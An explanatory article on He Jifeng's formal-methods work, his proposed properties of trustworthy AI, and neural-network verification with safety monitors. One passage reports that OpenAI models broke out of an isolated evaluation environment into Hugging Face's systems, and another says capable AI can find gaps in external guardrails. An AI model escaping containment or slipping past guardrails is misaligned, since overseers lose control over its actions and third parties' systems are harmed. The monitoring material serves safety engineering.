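# He Jifeng on trustworthy AI and the value alignment of large models

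## He Jifeng's career and the mathematics of correct programs

He Jifeng (何积丰; He is the family name) is a Chinese computer scientist, born in Shanghai in August 1943. He has worked for most of his life on formal methods, which describe computer systems mathematically so that people can prove claims about how they behave, such as that a program does what its designers want. Specialists know him best for *Unifying Theories of Programming*, the book he and the British computer scientist Tony Hoare published in 1998. He is an academician (院士), the Chinese title for an elected member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He turned to the safety of artificial intelligence in about 2017 and now speaks about it at public conferences.

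He gave one such speech on 30 October 2026 at the AI session of the World Laureates Forum, a meeting of leading scientists. The record consists of press summaries, not a transcript. According to 羊城派's *何积丰院士谈AI时代人才的三种能力* (2026), a report from the news app of the Yangcheng Evening News, he said that AI should never be a black box, and that its developers should make it explainable, verifiable and traceable as well as capable. He also said that AI carries out tasks well but has trouble defining the real research question, so people still have to supply the goals and the standards of judgement. 王 (2026), in *可信能力将成为AI下一个“决胜点”*, covering the same forum for Science and Technology Daily, traces his idea of trustworthy AI (可信人工智能) back to 2017 but names no speech or paper from that year. The term means AI whose safety and reliability its makers can justify with evidence. In 王's summary, he proposes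 building safety in early with formal methods and with alignment techniques, which aim to make an AI system's goals and behaviour agree with human intentions and values.

That is a lot to ask of a large model (大模型), the usual Chinese term for a very large neural network trained on broad data, such as the language model behind a chatbot. A language model predicts the next piece of text from statistical regularities. 王, not He, concludes that a system that predicts statistically cannot be right all the time, and that AI agents may always do something nobody foresaw. This would understandably trouble He, who has spent decades on proofs that hold for every input.

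He had already taken the subject to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2023, when the reliability of large language models was one of its main themes. Shanghai hosts the conference every year. The first was in 2018 (黄 and 乔, 2025, *从上海到世界*), and the dates for the 2026 meeting are 17 to 20 July (Chen, 2026, *AI for good, co-creating the future*).

### From Fudan to Oxford, Macau and back

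He graduated in mathematics from Fudan University in Shanghai in 1965 and joined East China Normal University, also in Shanghai, that year. He taught there as an assistant and then a lecturer, spent 1980 and 1981 as a visiting scholar at Stanford and the University of San Francisco, and became a full professor in 1986. In his first large project, in 1982, he led a team that built a relational database for Chinese characters as part of a State Council research programme. Chinese institutions used the database widely for office work.

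Hoare, who headed the Programming Research Group at Oxford, invited him there during a visit to China. He worked at Oxford as a senior researcher from 1983 (some biographies say 1984) until 1998, and kept his Shanghai post throughout. The two men began by asking what the first half of a program must do, at minimum, if the designer already has the second half and knows what the whole program must achieve. Their answer, the "weakest prespecification" of 1985, generalised an idea of the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra and already treated the missing half as something to calculate.

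In a letter of recommendation, Hoare later wrote that He Jifeng had formalised the definitions, postulated the axioms and proved the theorems for their 1998 book, while Hoare had discussed the goals with him and written much of the English prose. Such letters tend to be generous, but Jim Woodcock of the University of York, another leading researcher in the field, also rated He's contribution as at least equal to Hoare's.

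In 1998 He moved to Macau as a senior researcher at the United Nations University's International Institute for Software Technology. His work there included defining the exact meaning of Verilog, a language engineers use to describe computer chips. Accounts disagree on when he returned to Shanghai. East China Normal University names him as the first dean of its Software Engineering Institute, founded in January 2002. Some biographies say he returned in 2005, the year the Chinese Academy of Sciences elected him. He may have held the deanship for a while before leaving Macau for good. Tongji University, also in Shanghai, appointed him distinguished professor in 2019, and he joined its college of transport engineering. In autumn 2026 newspapers still called him a lifelong professor of East China Normal University.

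### His laboratories in Shanghai

He has held leading posts in four bodies at East China Normal University. Two have "trustworthy" in their names, and all four predate his turn to AI. The dates and descriptions below come from the university's *National Engineering Research Center for Trustworthy Embedded Software (under construction)*, a page that lists its laboratories, and from two shorter university pages.

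| Body | Set up | Work | He's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Engineering Institute | January 2002 | Teaching and research in software engineering | First dean, until 2019 |
| Engineering Research Center of Software and Hardware Co-design and Application | Approved October 2007 | Designing chips and programs together, and verifying the combination | Director of its second technical committee |
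| Shanghai Key Laboratory of Trustworthy Computing | Approved November 2007 | Theory of trustworthy computing, tools for building software, uses in aerospace, ocean work and finance | Director |
| National Engineering Research Center for Trustworthy Embedded Software | April 2013 | Modelling, measuring and testing the software inside machines | Chief scientist |

The last of these is the closest to industry. The university founded it with the 32nd Research Institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group. The institute contributed its own operating system for embedded software, the software that runs inside a machine and controls it. The centre's results have been used in railways, cars, nuclear power control, aerospace and military electronics. These systems are safety-critical, meaning their failure can injure people or do serious damage. East China Normal University's *National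 Engineering Research Center for Trustworthy Embedded Software Passed Inspection* confirms his post as chief scientist.

His AI posts are less clear. Shine's *Experts call for ethically responsible AI solutions*, a report from the 2023 WAIC, calls him director of the Shanghai Academy of Artificial Intelligence Industrial Technology. Elsewhere he is described as head of the Shanghai Huake Zhigu Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and as founder of an unnamed institute that applies AI to large industrial software systems. The two named institutes may well be the same body, but neither name is a translation of the other, so it is safer to treat them as separate. A Chinese biography also lists him as director of Shanghai's expert committee on AI safety.

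His teaching also reflects the change of subject. In 2004 he started a yearly summer school on trustworthy software for graduate students. The topic of its 21st session, the International Summer School on Trustworthy Software (2025), was "Formal Verification and Trustworthy AI". Formal verification means proving, usually with a computer's help, that a system meets its specification for all the inputs covered.

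### Programs as predicates

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do, written separately from how the system does it. In Hoare and He's theory, specifications and programs are both predicates, formulas that are true or false once their variables have values. *Unifying Model Execution and Deductive Verification with Interaction Trees in Isabelle/HOL* (2024), a later work that builds on the theory, describes these predicates as relating the initial values of variables to their final values. By convention, x stands for the value before the program runs and x' (read "x prime") for the value afterwards.

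Take a speed limiter in a small delivery vehicle. A requested speed x comes in, in kilometres per hour, and the program sends a speed x' on to the motor. The specification, S, is

x' ≤ 30

and the program, P, is

x' = min(x, 30)

where min picks the smaller of two numbers. The program meets the specification if P implies S for all values of x and x'. There are two cases to check. If the request is 30 or less, the program passes it on unchanged, so x' is at most 30. If the request is above 30, the program sends exactly 30. No other case exists, so the proof is complete, and it covers every number anyone could enter.

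Hoare and He call this relation refinement. A program refines a specification when the specification allows every possible behaviour of the program. They write this as S ⊑ P. *Automated Verification of Reactive and Concurrent Programs by Calculation* (2020) defines the symbol as "universally closed reverse implication". "Universally closed" means "for all values", and "reverse" means that the implication runs from the program to the specification.

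A proof can catch a faulty limiter that passes its tests. If a programmer forgets the limit and writes x' = x, tests with requests of 10, 20 and 30 all pass. But the proof fails because the implication is false at x = 45, where the program sends 45 to the motor.

A program can refine S and still be useless. For example, x' = 0 never lets the vehicle move, but it refines S because 0 is less than 30. S is too weak, so the designer needs a stronger specification, T: x' ≤ 30, and if x ≤ 30 then x' = x. The program x' = 0 does not refine T, but the original limiter P does. T also refines S, so S ⊑ T ⊑ P. Because implication is transitive, proving these two refinements also proves S ⊑ P. The designer can therefore build a program in steps, starting with a loose specification and tightening it, with a proof at each step, until a computer can execute the result.

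Each step permits fewer outputs. S permits any output up to 30, and P permits one output for each input. At the extreme, the predicate "false", which relates no input to any output, refines every specification. No computer can run it, but it shows a risk in the method, because an engineer who describes a program with contradictory formulas can "prove" anything about it.

The theory also has a formula for programs that run one after another. Program P followed by program Q relates x to x' if there is some middle value m such that P leads from x to m and Q leads from m to x'. If a calibration routine that adds 2 to its input runs after the limiter, the pair computes x' = min(x, 30) + 2, which can reach 32. The combination breaks the limit even though the limiter itself is correct, because a proof about one component does not cover the next.

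### Assumptions and guarantees

Relations between x and x' don't work well for programs that never finish. The theory gives an endless loop the weakest possible meaning, the predicate "true", since nothing restricts the final value. If the next instruction after the loop sets x to 3, the formula for running one program after another yields x' = 3, as if the computer had finished the endless loop and carried on.

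Hoare and He repaired this with two more variables. The variable ok is true if the program has started, and ok' is true if it has finished. With them they defined a form of specification called a design, written P ⊢ Q, which stands for

(ok ∧ P) ⇒ (ok' ∧ Q)

This means that if the program starts and the precondition P holds, then the program finishes and the postcondition Q holds. The designer assumes P, and the program guarantees Q.

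A sensible design for the limiter is x ≥ 0 ⊢ 0 ≤ x' ≤ 30, which assumes that the requested speed is never negative. The program x' = min(x, 30) meets this design. If a broken sensor delivers a request of −5, the program sends −5 to the motor. That is outside the range, but it doesn't violate the specification, because the left side of the implication is false and the whole formula is therefore true whatever the output. The design would also permit an output of 500, or a crash. The proof is still valid, but it gives no protection when its assumption fails.

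*Angelic Processes* (2015) states the exact rule for replacing one design with another. The design Q₀ ⊢ Q₁ refines P₀ ⊢ P₁ when, for all values, P₀ implies Q₀, and P₀ and Q₁ together imply P₁. A replacement may therefore assume less and guarantee more. For example, a limiter that turns negative requests into 0 and guarantees 0 ≤ x' ≤ 30 for every input can replace the one above. A limiter that works only for requests between 0 and 100 is not an acceptable replacement, because the original design also covered a request of 110.

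The proof concerns only x', the number that the program sends to the motor, so applying it to the vehicle also assumes that the real speed matches x'. A loaded vehicle on a steep hill may roll at 40 while x' stays at 30. To prove something about the vehicle, an engineer must add variables for the slope, the brakes and the real speed, and describe how they behave. Someone must then take measurements to check whether the real hill and brakes fit that description, because mathematics cannot settle it.

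Systems engineers arrived at a very similar idea, the contract, which pairs an assumption with a guarantee. *Unifying Theories of Reactive Design Contracts* (2017) notes the striking resemblance, and also a limit of the original theory. Designs on their own describe only programs that start, compute and stop. Later researchers added traces, records of what has happened so far, to describe systems such as train controllers, which exchange signals with their surroundings all day.

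### From one program to a whole system

A correct program can still fail if the compiler, which translates it into machine instructions, makes a mistake or if the chip underneath has a fault. He Jifeng had worked on this problem before the 1998 book, which grew partly out of that work. From 1989 Hoare led ProCoS ("Provably Correct Systems"), a European project with partners in Denmark and Germany that studied how to verify a system from its requirements to its compiled code. He Jifeng worked mainly on the compiler. With Ian Page and Jonathan Bowen, he also developed a provably correct way to turn programs in Occam, a language for parallel computing, directly into circuits of logic gates. In 1994 he published a book on the subject, *Provably Correct Systems*.

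If every translation is a refinement, the chain from S to T to P can continue through machine code to hardware, and a guarantee proved for S also holds for the hardware. But people describe these levels in different mathematics. Requirements may involve time, programs have variables, and circuits have signals. Hoare and He connected the different theories, which is why the book's title includes the word "unifying". They used pairs of functions, one that carries statements from a richer theory into a simpler one and another that carries them back, so that a result proved in one theory can be used in the other. In 2017, He and Qin Li published a modelling language that describes a control program together with the physical world it acts on, which is what the vehicle on the hill would require.

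Chinese industry took up the more practical side of this work. He told 新民周刊 (Xinmin Weekly) in 2021 that technology from a project led by his university was used in the automatic docking of the Tiangong-1 space laboratory with the Shenzhou spacecraft and in Shanghai's first driverless metro trains. By the magazine's count, more than 50 space missions had used the project's technology. His team had also worked since 2012 with Casco, a maker of railway signalling, on train control for Shanghai's metro line 17 and the light railway in Addis Ababa. According to one account in the article, his formal methods cut the testing of satellite software from one or two months to three to five days. That account comes from people close to the project and doesn't include how many faults the methods caught. According to the same article, deep faults in timing and complex control logic still turn up in spacecraft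 software.

In 新民周刊's *华东师大工科* (2021), he called control software the nerve centre of heavy industrial equipment and compared his team's work to making a good whetstone for it. The team was already talking about breaking open the "black box", by which it then meant control software. The first difficulty was analysis, because a customer's requirements for one such system can run to several hundred pages and conditions such as network delay keep changing. Engineers have to turn those requirements into a specification before they can prove anything.

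## The properties He asks of a trustworthy AI system

"Trustworthy" is a loose requirement that engineers have to make exact. He Jifeng divides it into properties, but his list changed between 2023 and 2026. Shine quoted one sentence from him at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2023, which listed four factors. The press summaries of his talk on 30 October 2026 list three properties, and only traceability is on both lists.

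| Property | July 2023 | 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data security | Named | Not reported |
| Credible network environment | Named | Not reported |
| Law and ethics | Named | Reported only as a skill people need |
| Traceability | Named, with accountability | Named, with responsibility |
| Explainability | Not quoted | Named |
| Verifiability | Not quoted | Named |

Three of the four factors He named in 2023 (data, network and law) concern a system's surroundings, while the properties added in 2026 concern the system itself. One of these, verifiability, comes from his own field. He may not have dropped any properties between the two lists, since journalists chose one sentence in 2023 and condensed a whole talk in 2026, and may have left some out.

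Both of He's lists are short by the standards of the field. 李, 刘, 杨 and colleagues, in *可信人工智能系统的质量属性与实践*, examined 34 literature reviews published before March 2022 and found 21 attributes that researchers connect with trustworthy AI. Most of the research dealt with safety and privacy. Neither of He's lists mentions fairness, although speakers at the October forum discussed algorithmic bias. A bank's lending model could be explainable, verifiable and traceable and still treat some applicants unfairly.

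### Data, networks and the law

Data security means preventing unauthorised access to the data a system learns from and works on. A large model can itself leak data, as *面向在线生成式人工智能服务的隐私保护方法* (齐, 王, 杨 and colleagues, 2026) describes. When a user uploads a question containing private details and the company trains a model on it, the model memorises the details and may later reveal them to someone else. Most services try to remove sensitive details from the question first, but this works only as well as the software that recognises them. 齐 and colleagues propose improving that software with the sensitive data already on users' devices, without exposing that data.

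To test for such leaks, a developer can plant an invented phone number in the training data and then try to make the model produce it. A mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence. CSET's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an American research centre's translation of a paper co-written by a Chinese state think tank, recommends two methods. One is federated learning, in which devices train on their own data and share only the resulting changes to the model. The other is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. In the usual definition, a training procedure M has this property if

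Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ A]

for all data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set A of possible results. The smaller the number ε, the better the protection. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 per cent. Like a proof about a program, the guarantee covers every case. But it concerns single records, so it gives little protection to a secret that appears in a thousand of them.

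Shine did not report what He meant by a credible network environment. The phrase most naturally means that nobody can tamper with data and programs as they travel between machines. In the delivery vehicle, for instance, the proof about the limiter gives no assurance if an intruder can install a different program in its place. Digital signatures guard against this, because they let the vehicle check that a program comes from its maker and that nobody has altered it. They do not protect against an attacker who changes what a camera sees. *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (Wang, 2023), a slide presentation from the state-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, mentions a reported attack in which the company RealAI unlocked 19 phones with specially made glasses that fooled face recognition. Neither of He's lists includes resistance to such attacks, which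 engineers call robustness.

The last item on the 2023 list was "legal ethics" in Shine's English. That phrase normally refers to the professional conduct of lawyers, so he presumably meant law and ethics. An auditor can look for evidence of lawfulness, such as users' consent or a licence for the training data. There is no comparable document for ethics, and the quoted sentence gives no test for it.

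### Traceability

A traceable system lets people work out how a result arose and who is responsible for it. It should record which version of the model ran, what input it received, which tools it used and who approved its actions, so that an investigator can follow the events step by step after an accident. He Jifeng also stated this purpose in October 2026, when 羊城派 reported him as saying that people must be able to establish responsibility when problems occur.

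Without such a record, everyone involved can blame someone else. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Wang Liang and Liu Yufei, in *How is "Trust" Between Humans and Machines Possible?*, argue that this gap arises because an AI system is not a moral agent and because responsibility for it is split among many people. As remedies, they propose "tracing", which re-establishes who answers for the system, and "tracking", which keeps the system's behaviour responsive to human values and moral reasons. Traceability in He's sense corresponds to tracing, while tracking is closer to value alignment.

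Records alone may not settle who is responsible for an error. Chen Xiaoping, who directs the robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, said in July 2026 that black-box models make responsibility less clear, especially once they are part of agents that can act (招, 刘 and 孔, 2026, *人工智能安全风险凸显*). Suppose an AI purchasing agent orders 400 valves instead of 40. The log shows which model placed the order and what it had read beforehand, but it may not show why the model chose 400. The buyer, the developer and the company that runs the agent can then still argue about whose mistake it was.

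### Explainability and verifiability

Explainability means that people can understand why the system produced a particular result, which would answer the question about the valves. Explanations need testing too. If a bank says its model refused a loan because the applicant's income was too low, a tester can raise the income, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. If the model still refuses the loan, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. Such tests can expose a model that has been giving correct results for bad reasons and will fail when circumstances change.

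He Jifeng said that AI should never be a black box. He probably meant this as a goal for developers, since in the same talk he discussed how people should work with the AI they already have. Taken literally, the remark would rule out today's large models, because engineers can read every number inside a neural network and still not know why it gave a certain answer.

Verifiability means that other people can check what a developer claims about a system. The evidence ranges from tests that anyone can repeat to a proof covering every permitted input. As with the faulty limiter, a proof can catch a failure that no tester tried. Whitfield Diffie, an American cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued for proof in Beijing in June 2026. According to 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026), Diffie said that the current approach to AI safety, which relies on feedback, works poorly. He said engineers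 should write a formal specification, then the program, and then prove that the program meets it. He expects AI to do the proving. Hoare and He's theory supports the same order of work, but developers of large models mostly don't follow it. They train a network on examples, and no specification states the right output for every input.

He lists both explainability and verifiability, and a system can have one without the other. In the speed limiter example, if a large neural network chooses the requested speed x and the limiter still sends min(x, 30) to the motor, the earlier proof still holds because it covers every x, even though nobody understands how the network chooses. If the limiter is replaced with a rule that subtracts 10 from any request above 30, the system is easy to understand but unsafe, because it turns a request of 45 into 35.

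He Jifeng does not rank the two in the reported remarks. Which matters more depends on the use. A passenger in the vehicle benefits more from the proof, while someone the bank has refused a loan wants the reason.

The limiter works because the motor's only input passes through it. An AI agent that can browse the web and run commands has many ways to act that don't go through a limiter. At the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Gao Xinbo, the president of Xidian University, said that patches and guardrails added from outside no longer work, because AI that can reason, plan and use tools can find the gaps in them (龙 and 王, 2026, *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线*). At the same forum, Xiong Hui of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) said that outside rules and penalties make AI afraid to do harm, limits built into the mathematics and algorithms make it unable to, and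 alignment with human values makes it unwilling to. He said most current work is still on rules and penalties.

These remarks support He's demand, in Wang's summary, that developers build trustworthiness into all of research and development rather than only declare principles. The summary places his early safety mechanisms at two stages, "knowledge understanding" and "risk mitigation", but does not explain what an engineer would do at either.

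### The risks he names

In the October talk, He warned about AI output that reads fluently but contains errors, about hidden defects, and about misuse, which he expects to do more damage as AI becomes more capable. Verifiability and explainability help against errors and defects. They do much less against misuse, because a forger can still make a fake picture with a well-understood and fully verified image generator. Traceability can help the police find the forger afterwards, and the risk of being caught may deter some people. To prevent misuse, he called for both technical measures and governance, but the press summary does not list them.

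In the reported remarks of 2023 and 2026, he does not name privacy leaks or loss of control as risks. His demand for data security suggests that he had leaks in mind. There is less sign that he was thinking of loss of control, though by October there was a prominent example. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had got out of control during an internal evaluation. 招, 刘 and 孔 reported that the models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for open-source AI. Traceability would help engineers reconstruct such an event. To prevent one, they would need a barrier verified to hold against everything the models might try.

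### What people still have to do

Much of the October talk was about education. According to 羊城派, He said that AI struggles to detect hidden defects and risks and to define research problems. He said people used to learn things to produce answers themselves, but basic knowledge is now an "inner yardstick" for checking AI's answers. Without it, people are easily taken in by fluent mistakes. He wants education to concentrate on defining problems, verifying AI output and making moral judgements. In this talk he treats ethics, which his 2023 list required of AI systems, as an ability that people must have.

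He recommended two exercises for students, debugging and fault injection. Debugging is finding and repairing faults in a program. Fault injection is deliberately putting a fault into a working system to see whether the system can cope with it, or whether people and tests notice it. Suppose a program reports the average temperature in a cold store from the last 24 hourly readings, and the teacher changes it to add up only 23 readings but still divide by 24. If every reading is 4 degrees, the program now reports 3.83, so a student who only checks whether the result looks reasonable will miss the fault. A student can catch it by entering 24 equal readings, knowing that the average of identical numbers must be that same number.

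### How his account compares with 2026

He's claim about research problems had support among Chinese scientists. At the conference in July 2026, Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, said that AI's success rate on programming tasks had risen from about 5 to 88 per cent in a year. But Zhou said that the best large models completed only 3 per cent of tasks that required a scientific discovery from beginning to end, and that this figure had barely changed in 18 months. Jin Qinxian of Changping Laboratory said that AI lacked the "scientific taste" to propose a disruptive hypothesis.

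But Zhou's 3 per cent measures whether AI finishes a piece of research, not whether it can choose a good question. Zhou attributed the figure to feedback, since a computer can check code in seconds while an experiment may take months. If Zhou is right, AI may improve quickly wherever checking becomes fast, and "taste" may be less of an obstacle than it seems. The other speakers whom Long and Wang quote were also less categorical than He Jifeng. Chen Xinwen of Guangzhou Laboratory said that AI had begun to connect the whole cycle from hypothesis to experiment, though with modest results so far. Wu Nengyou of Laoshan Laboratory said that AI had solved a decades-old problem in ocean science by proposing mathematical expressions that people could understand and test. Wu still thought that AI could not judge which hypotheses were worth pursuing, and suggested that AI produce them in bulk, simulations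 filter them and scientists make the final choice.

Mathematics is a good test because proofs can be checked. At the October forum, the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon said that AI was already very capable at solving problems but was basically using existing methods. Judgements like this go out of date quickly, but He's claim does not depend on it, because an AI system that proves a famous conjecture, by whatever method, answers a question that people had already asked. To refute him, an AI system would have to pose a question of its own that mathematicians found worth their time.

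His claim about hidden defects is weaker, at least for software. The OpenAI models could hardly have left an isolated environment and entered another company's systems without finding weaknesses that engineers on both sides had overlooked. Security researchers use AI to audit programs because it can find such weaknesses. His claim would be stronger if he meant that AI misses faults in its own work, or faults that show only when someone knows what the program is for. In the cold store, an auditor has to know that the owner wants the average of all 24 readings to recognize that dividing the sum of only 23 by 24 is a mistake.

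His classroom exercise could help settle the matter. An examiner could inject 100 faults into a program, give copies to experienced students and to an AI system, and count how many each found. The result would apply only to the kinds of fault the examiner had thought of.

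## Formal verification of AI in vehicles and industrial control

Unlike an examiner's list of injected faults, a proof also covers inputs nobody thought of. He Jifeng wants AI developers to use formal methods early, but 王 reports the proposal in one sentence, without the reasoning behind it. 王 also argues, without attributing the point to He, that safety work must begin before a system is running, and that AI with a role in society may need physical and logical laws as a new technical foundation.

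王 does not report He Jifeng speaking about vehicles, trains or factories. His experience of them comes from programs that people wrote line by line, such as the control software for Shanghai's metro. Training a neural network produces thousands or billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. But the network is still a mathematical function, so one can ask, as Hoare and He did of programs, whether every permitted input leads to a permitted output.

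The modelling language that he and Qin Li published in 2017 is one of the links between his older theory and AI in machines. It describes quantities that change continuously, such as a train's position, together with a controller that acts at separate moments, and it uses clocks and signals to coordinate parts that run in parallel. Their theoretical paper gives the language an exact meaning and a set of algebraic laws, but doesn't test it on a neural network. A network could replace the controller in such a description, but someone would then have to prove properties of the network.

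### Inputs, outputs and a proof

The engineer chooses a set of inputs X and a set of safe outputs Y. If f is the function that the network computes, the claim to prove is

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

A neural-network verifier tries to prove that a network's outputs meet one condition whenever its inputs meet another. These two conditions are the assumption and guarantee of a Hoare and He design in another notation. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile of the computer scientist Huan Zhang, lists guiding vehicles, controlling chemical plants and dispensing medicines as uses for such proofs. Zhang advises the team behind α,β-CROWN, the program that won the 2026 edition of an annual contest for these verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest's problems, each of which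 consists of a network, the two conditions and a time limit. A verifier can prove the property, find an input that violates it, or run out of time.

The contest's best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice, of which the one with the lowest score is chosen. One of the ten properties covers situations where the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. X contains all such situations within certain ranges, and Y contains all outputs in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

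### Two units that cancel out

Most of the networks in the contest use units that compute ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with 0. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two units that both compute ReLU(x). The output y is the first unit's value minus the second's, so y is always 0. Suppose the engineer wants to prove only that y lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

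The quickest method is to work out a range for each unit and combine the ranges. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so the method gives y a range of [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property, even though the property is true. For y to equal 1, the first unit would need x = 1 and the second would need x = 0. The method includes this impossible case because it treats the units as independent, although both depend on the same x.

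The verifier can fix this by keeping the formula instead of only the range. Because x is never negative here, ReLU(x) is x. The verifier can therefore write both units as x, so the output is x − x = 0, which proves the property.

Another option is to keep the crude method but cut X into pieces. For x between 0 and 0.5, both units lie between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The same bounds on y hold for x between 0.5 and 1, so two pieces are enough. Proving that y stays within 0.1 would need ten pieces, and with several inputs the numbers of pieces multiply. Cutting each of ACAS Xu's five inputs into ten gives 100,000 boxes. A colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, too many for this method.

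Things get harder when x can be negative. If x runs from −1 to 1, a unit may be off (output 0) or on (output x), and no single straight line describes both. A verifier can enclose the unit between two lines instead. ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2 on this range, and it never falls below ax for any slope a between 0 and 1. Using the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second gives

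y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − ax

With a = 0, the right side can reach 1, which is no better than before. With a = 1/2, the x cancels and y ≤ 1/2. By the same argument, y ≥ −1/2, so the property holds. α,β-CROWN automatically searches for good slopes like this one across all the units of a network. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) uses a related method, bounding several units jointly to preserve more of the relation between them.

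These lines are too loose to prove that y stays within 0.4, so the verifier has to treat "on" and "off" as separate cases. In each case the network is linear and y is exactly 0. Two units have four combinations of on and off, although only two can occur here because the units share an input. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations. ACAS Xu's networks have 300 units each, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Exact methods are still usable because most combinations never arise and good bounds let the verifier rule out whole groups of them at once.

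### How large a network can be

The networks in the 2026 contest differ in size by a factor of more than ten thousand. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Task | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Turn advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice |
| Settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Breaches of electrical limits stay small |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate responds sensibly to changed sensor readings |
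| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to a photo do not alter the answer |
| General photo classification (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | The same, for changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

These are the sizes of the test problems, and a verifier may run out of time on any of them. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to difficulty, which depends partly on how many units can switch between on and off. If only one pixel of a photo can change, few units switch, and even a very large network may be manageable. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen gave evidence for this with a program that rewrites a network to have more units that can switch while computing the same function. The rewritten networks are harder to verify.

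For the contest, Konstantin Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easy to verify. He used 10,000 test images for each classifier and allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image. One seven-layer network correctly classified 83.54 per cent of a set of small photos in ten categories. For 66.04 per cent of all the photos, the verifier also proved that the answer would stay correct if every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, shifted by up to 2. A network trained for shifts of up to 8 classified 57.19 per cent correctly and had proofs for 35.49 per cent. Across all six networks, the verifier ran out of time on about 5 per cent of the images.

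Developers thus give up some accuracy to make networks provable. The same figures support He's wish to bring formal methods in early, because much of the networks' provability comes from how developers trained them. Finding a proof is much harder for an engineer who starts only after the network is finished.

Formal verification still cannot handle large models. One safety problem in the contest requires a chatbot to recognise when a user is asking whether it is human, however the user words the question. The proof covers only a two-layer network of about 4,000 parameters, which sorts sentences into two classes after a language model has turned each one into a list of numbers. The designers suggest using such verified classifiers as filters around larger systems.

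### Guarding a network without proving it

Engineers can also leave the large network unverified and verify a simpler system around it. A monitor checks each action before the machine carries it out, and a fallback controller takes over when the check fails. The speed limiter was the simplest case because it only had to check the requested speed. A monitor for avoiding obstacles also needs information about the road.

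Suppose a neural network drives a delivery vehicle towards a stationary obstacle d metres away. The vehicle's speed is v, it can accelerate by at most A, and its brakes slow it by b. The monitor checks every T seconds and leaves the network in control only if

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b) ≤ d

The first two terms are the furthest the vehicle can travel before the next check, at full acceleration. The last term is the distance it would then need to stop. At 10 metres per second, with A = 2, b = 5 and a check every half second, the left side is 5 + 0.25 + 12.1 = 17.35 metres. The monitor therefore leaves the network in control if there are 20 metres of free road, but brakes if there are only 17. The vehicle then needs 10 metres to stop.

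The proof is by induction on the monitor's checks. The monitor leaves the network in control only after establishing that the vehicle will have room to brake at the next check, so a vehicle that starts with enough room always has enough. As with the limiter, engineers can replace the network with one a thousand times larger without changing the proof.

*Case Study* (2024) describes a more elaborate version for a small wheeled robot in simulation. A neural network steers the robot among obstacles while a verifier calculates where the robot could go next. If the verifier cannot confirm that the path is safe, a separate obstacle-avoidance controller takes over. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies both approaches to a car on a highway, using the same mathematical model of the road to build a monitor and to verify the network directly. It uses KeYmaera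 X, a tool for proofs about systems that combine programs with physical motion.

A monitor needs a safe action to fall back on. For a slow delivery vehicle, braking is usually safe, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, and shutting down a chemical reactor too abruptly may itself be dangerous. A cautious monitor can also intervene so often that the network rarely controls the vehicle, and the proof would not show this.

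### Ice, cameras and unfamiliar signs

The braking proof assumes that b is 5, as on a dry road. On ice b might be 2, and the vehicle would need 25 metres to stop from the same speed. A monitor that still used 5 would leave the network in control 18 metres from the obstacle, and the vehicle would hit it. The theorem would still be true, but it wouldn't apply on ice because its assumption about b wouldn't hold.

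This objection applies to all verification of physical systems, and the contest has several examples. In the power-grid problem, the verifier checks the network's proposals against limits such as those on voltage, generator output and transmission-line load. The problem's designers acknowledge that the variations in demand it considers do not exactly match physical laws. In another problem, a second neural network is used in place of a small drone's real movement. Users of KeYmaera X had the same difficulty in their highway study, where the written specification and the simulator disagreed.

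Defenders of verification can reply that a proof at least forces engineers to write their assumptions down. If the proof assumes b = 5, a vehicle can measure its grip on the road and slow down when the assumption fails. Engineers can also prove the result for a range of values, say every b from 2 to 8, but the vehicle must then drive more cautiously. These are good answers for hazards somebody has listed, but they don't help with a hazard missing from the model, such as a collapsed bridge. 王 makes a similar point about AI in general, that when the problem itself changes, the AI's earlier reliability no longer has a reference point.

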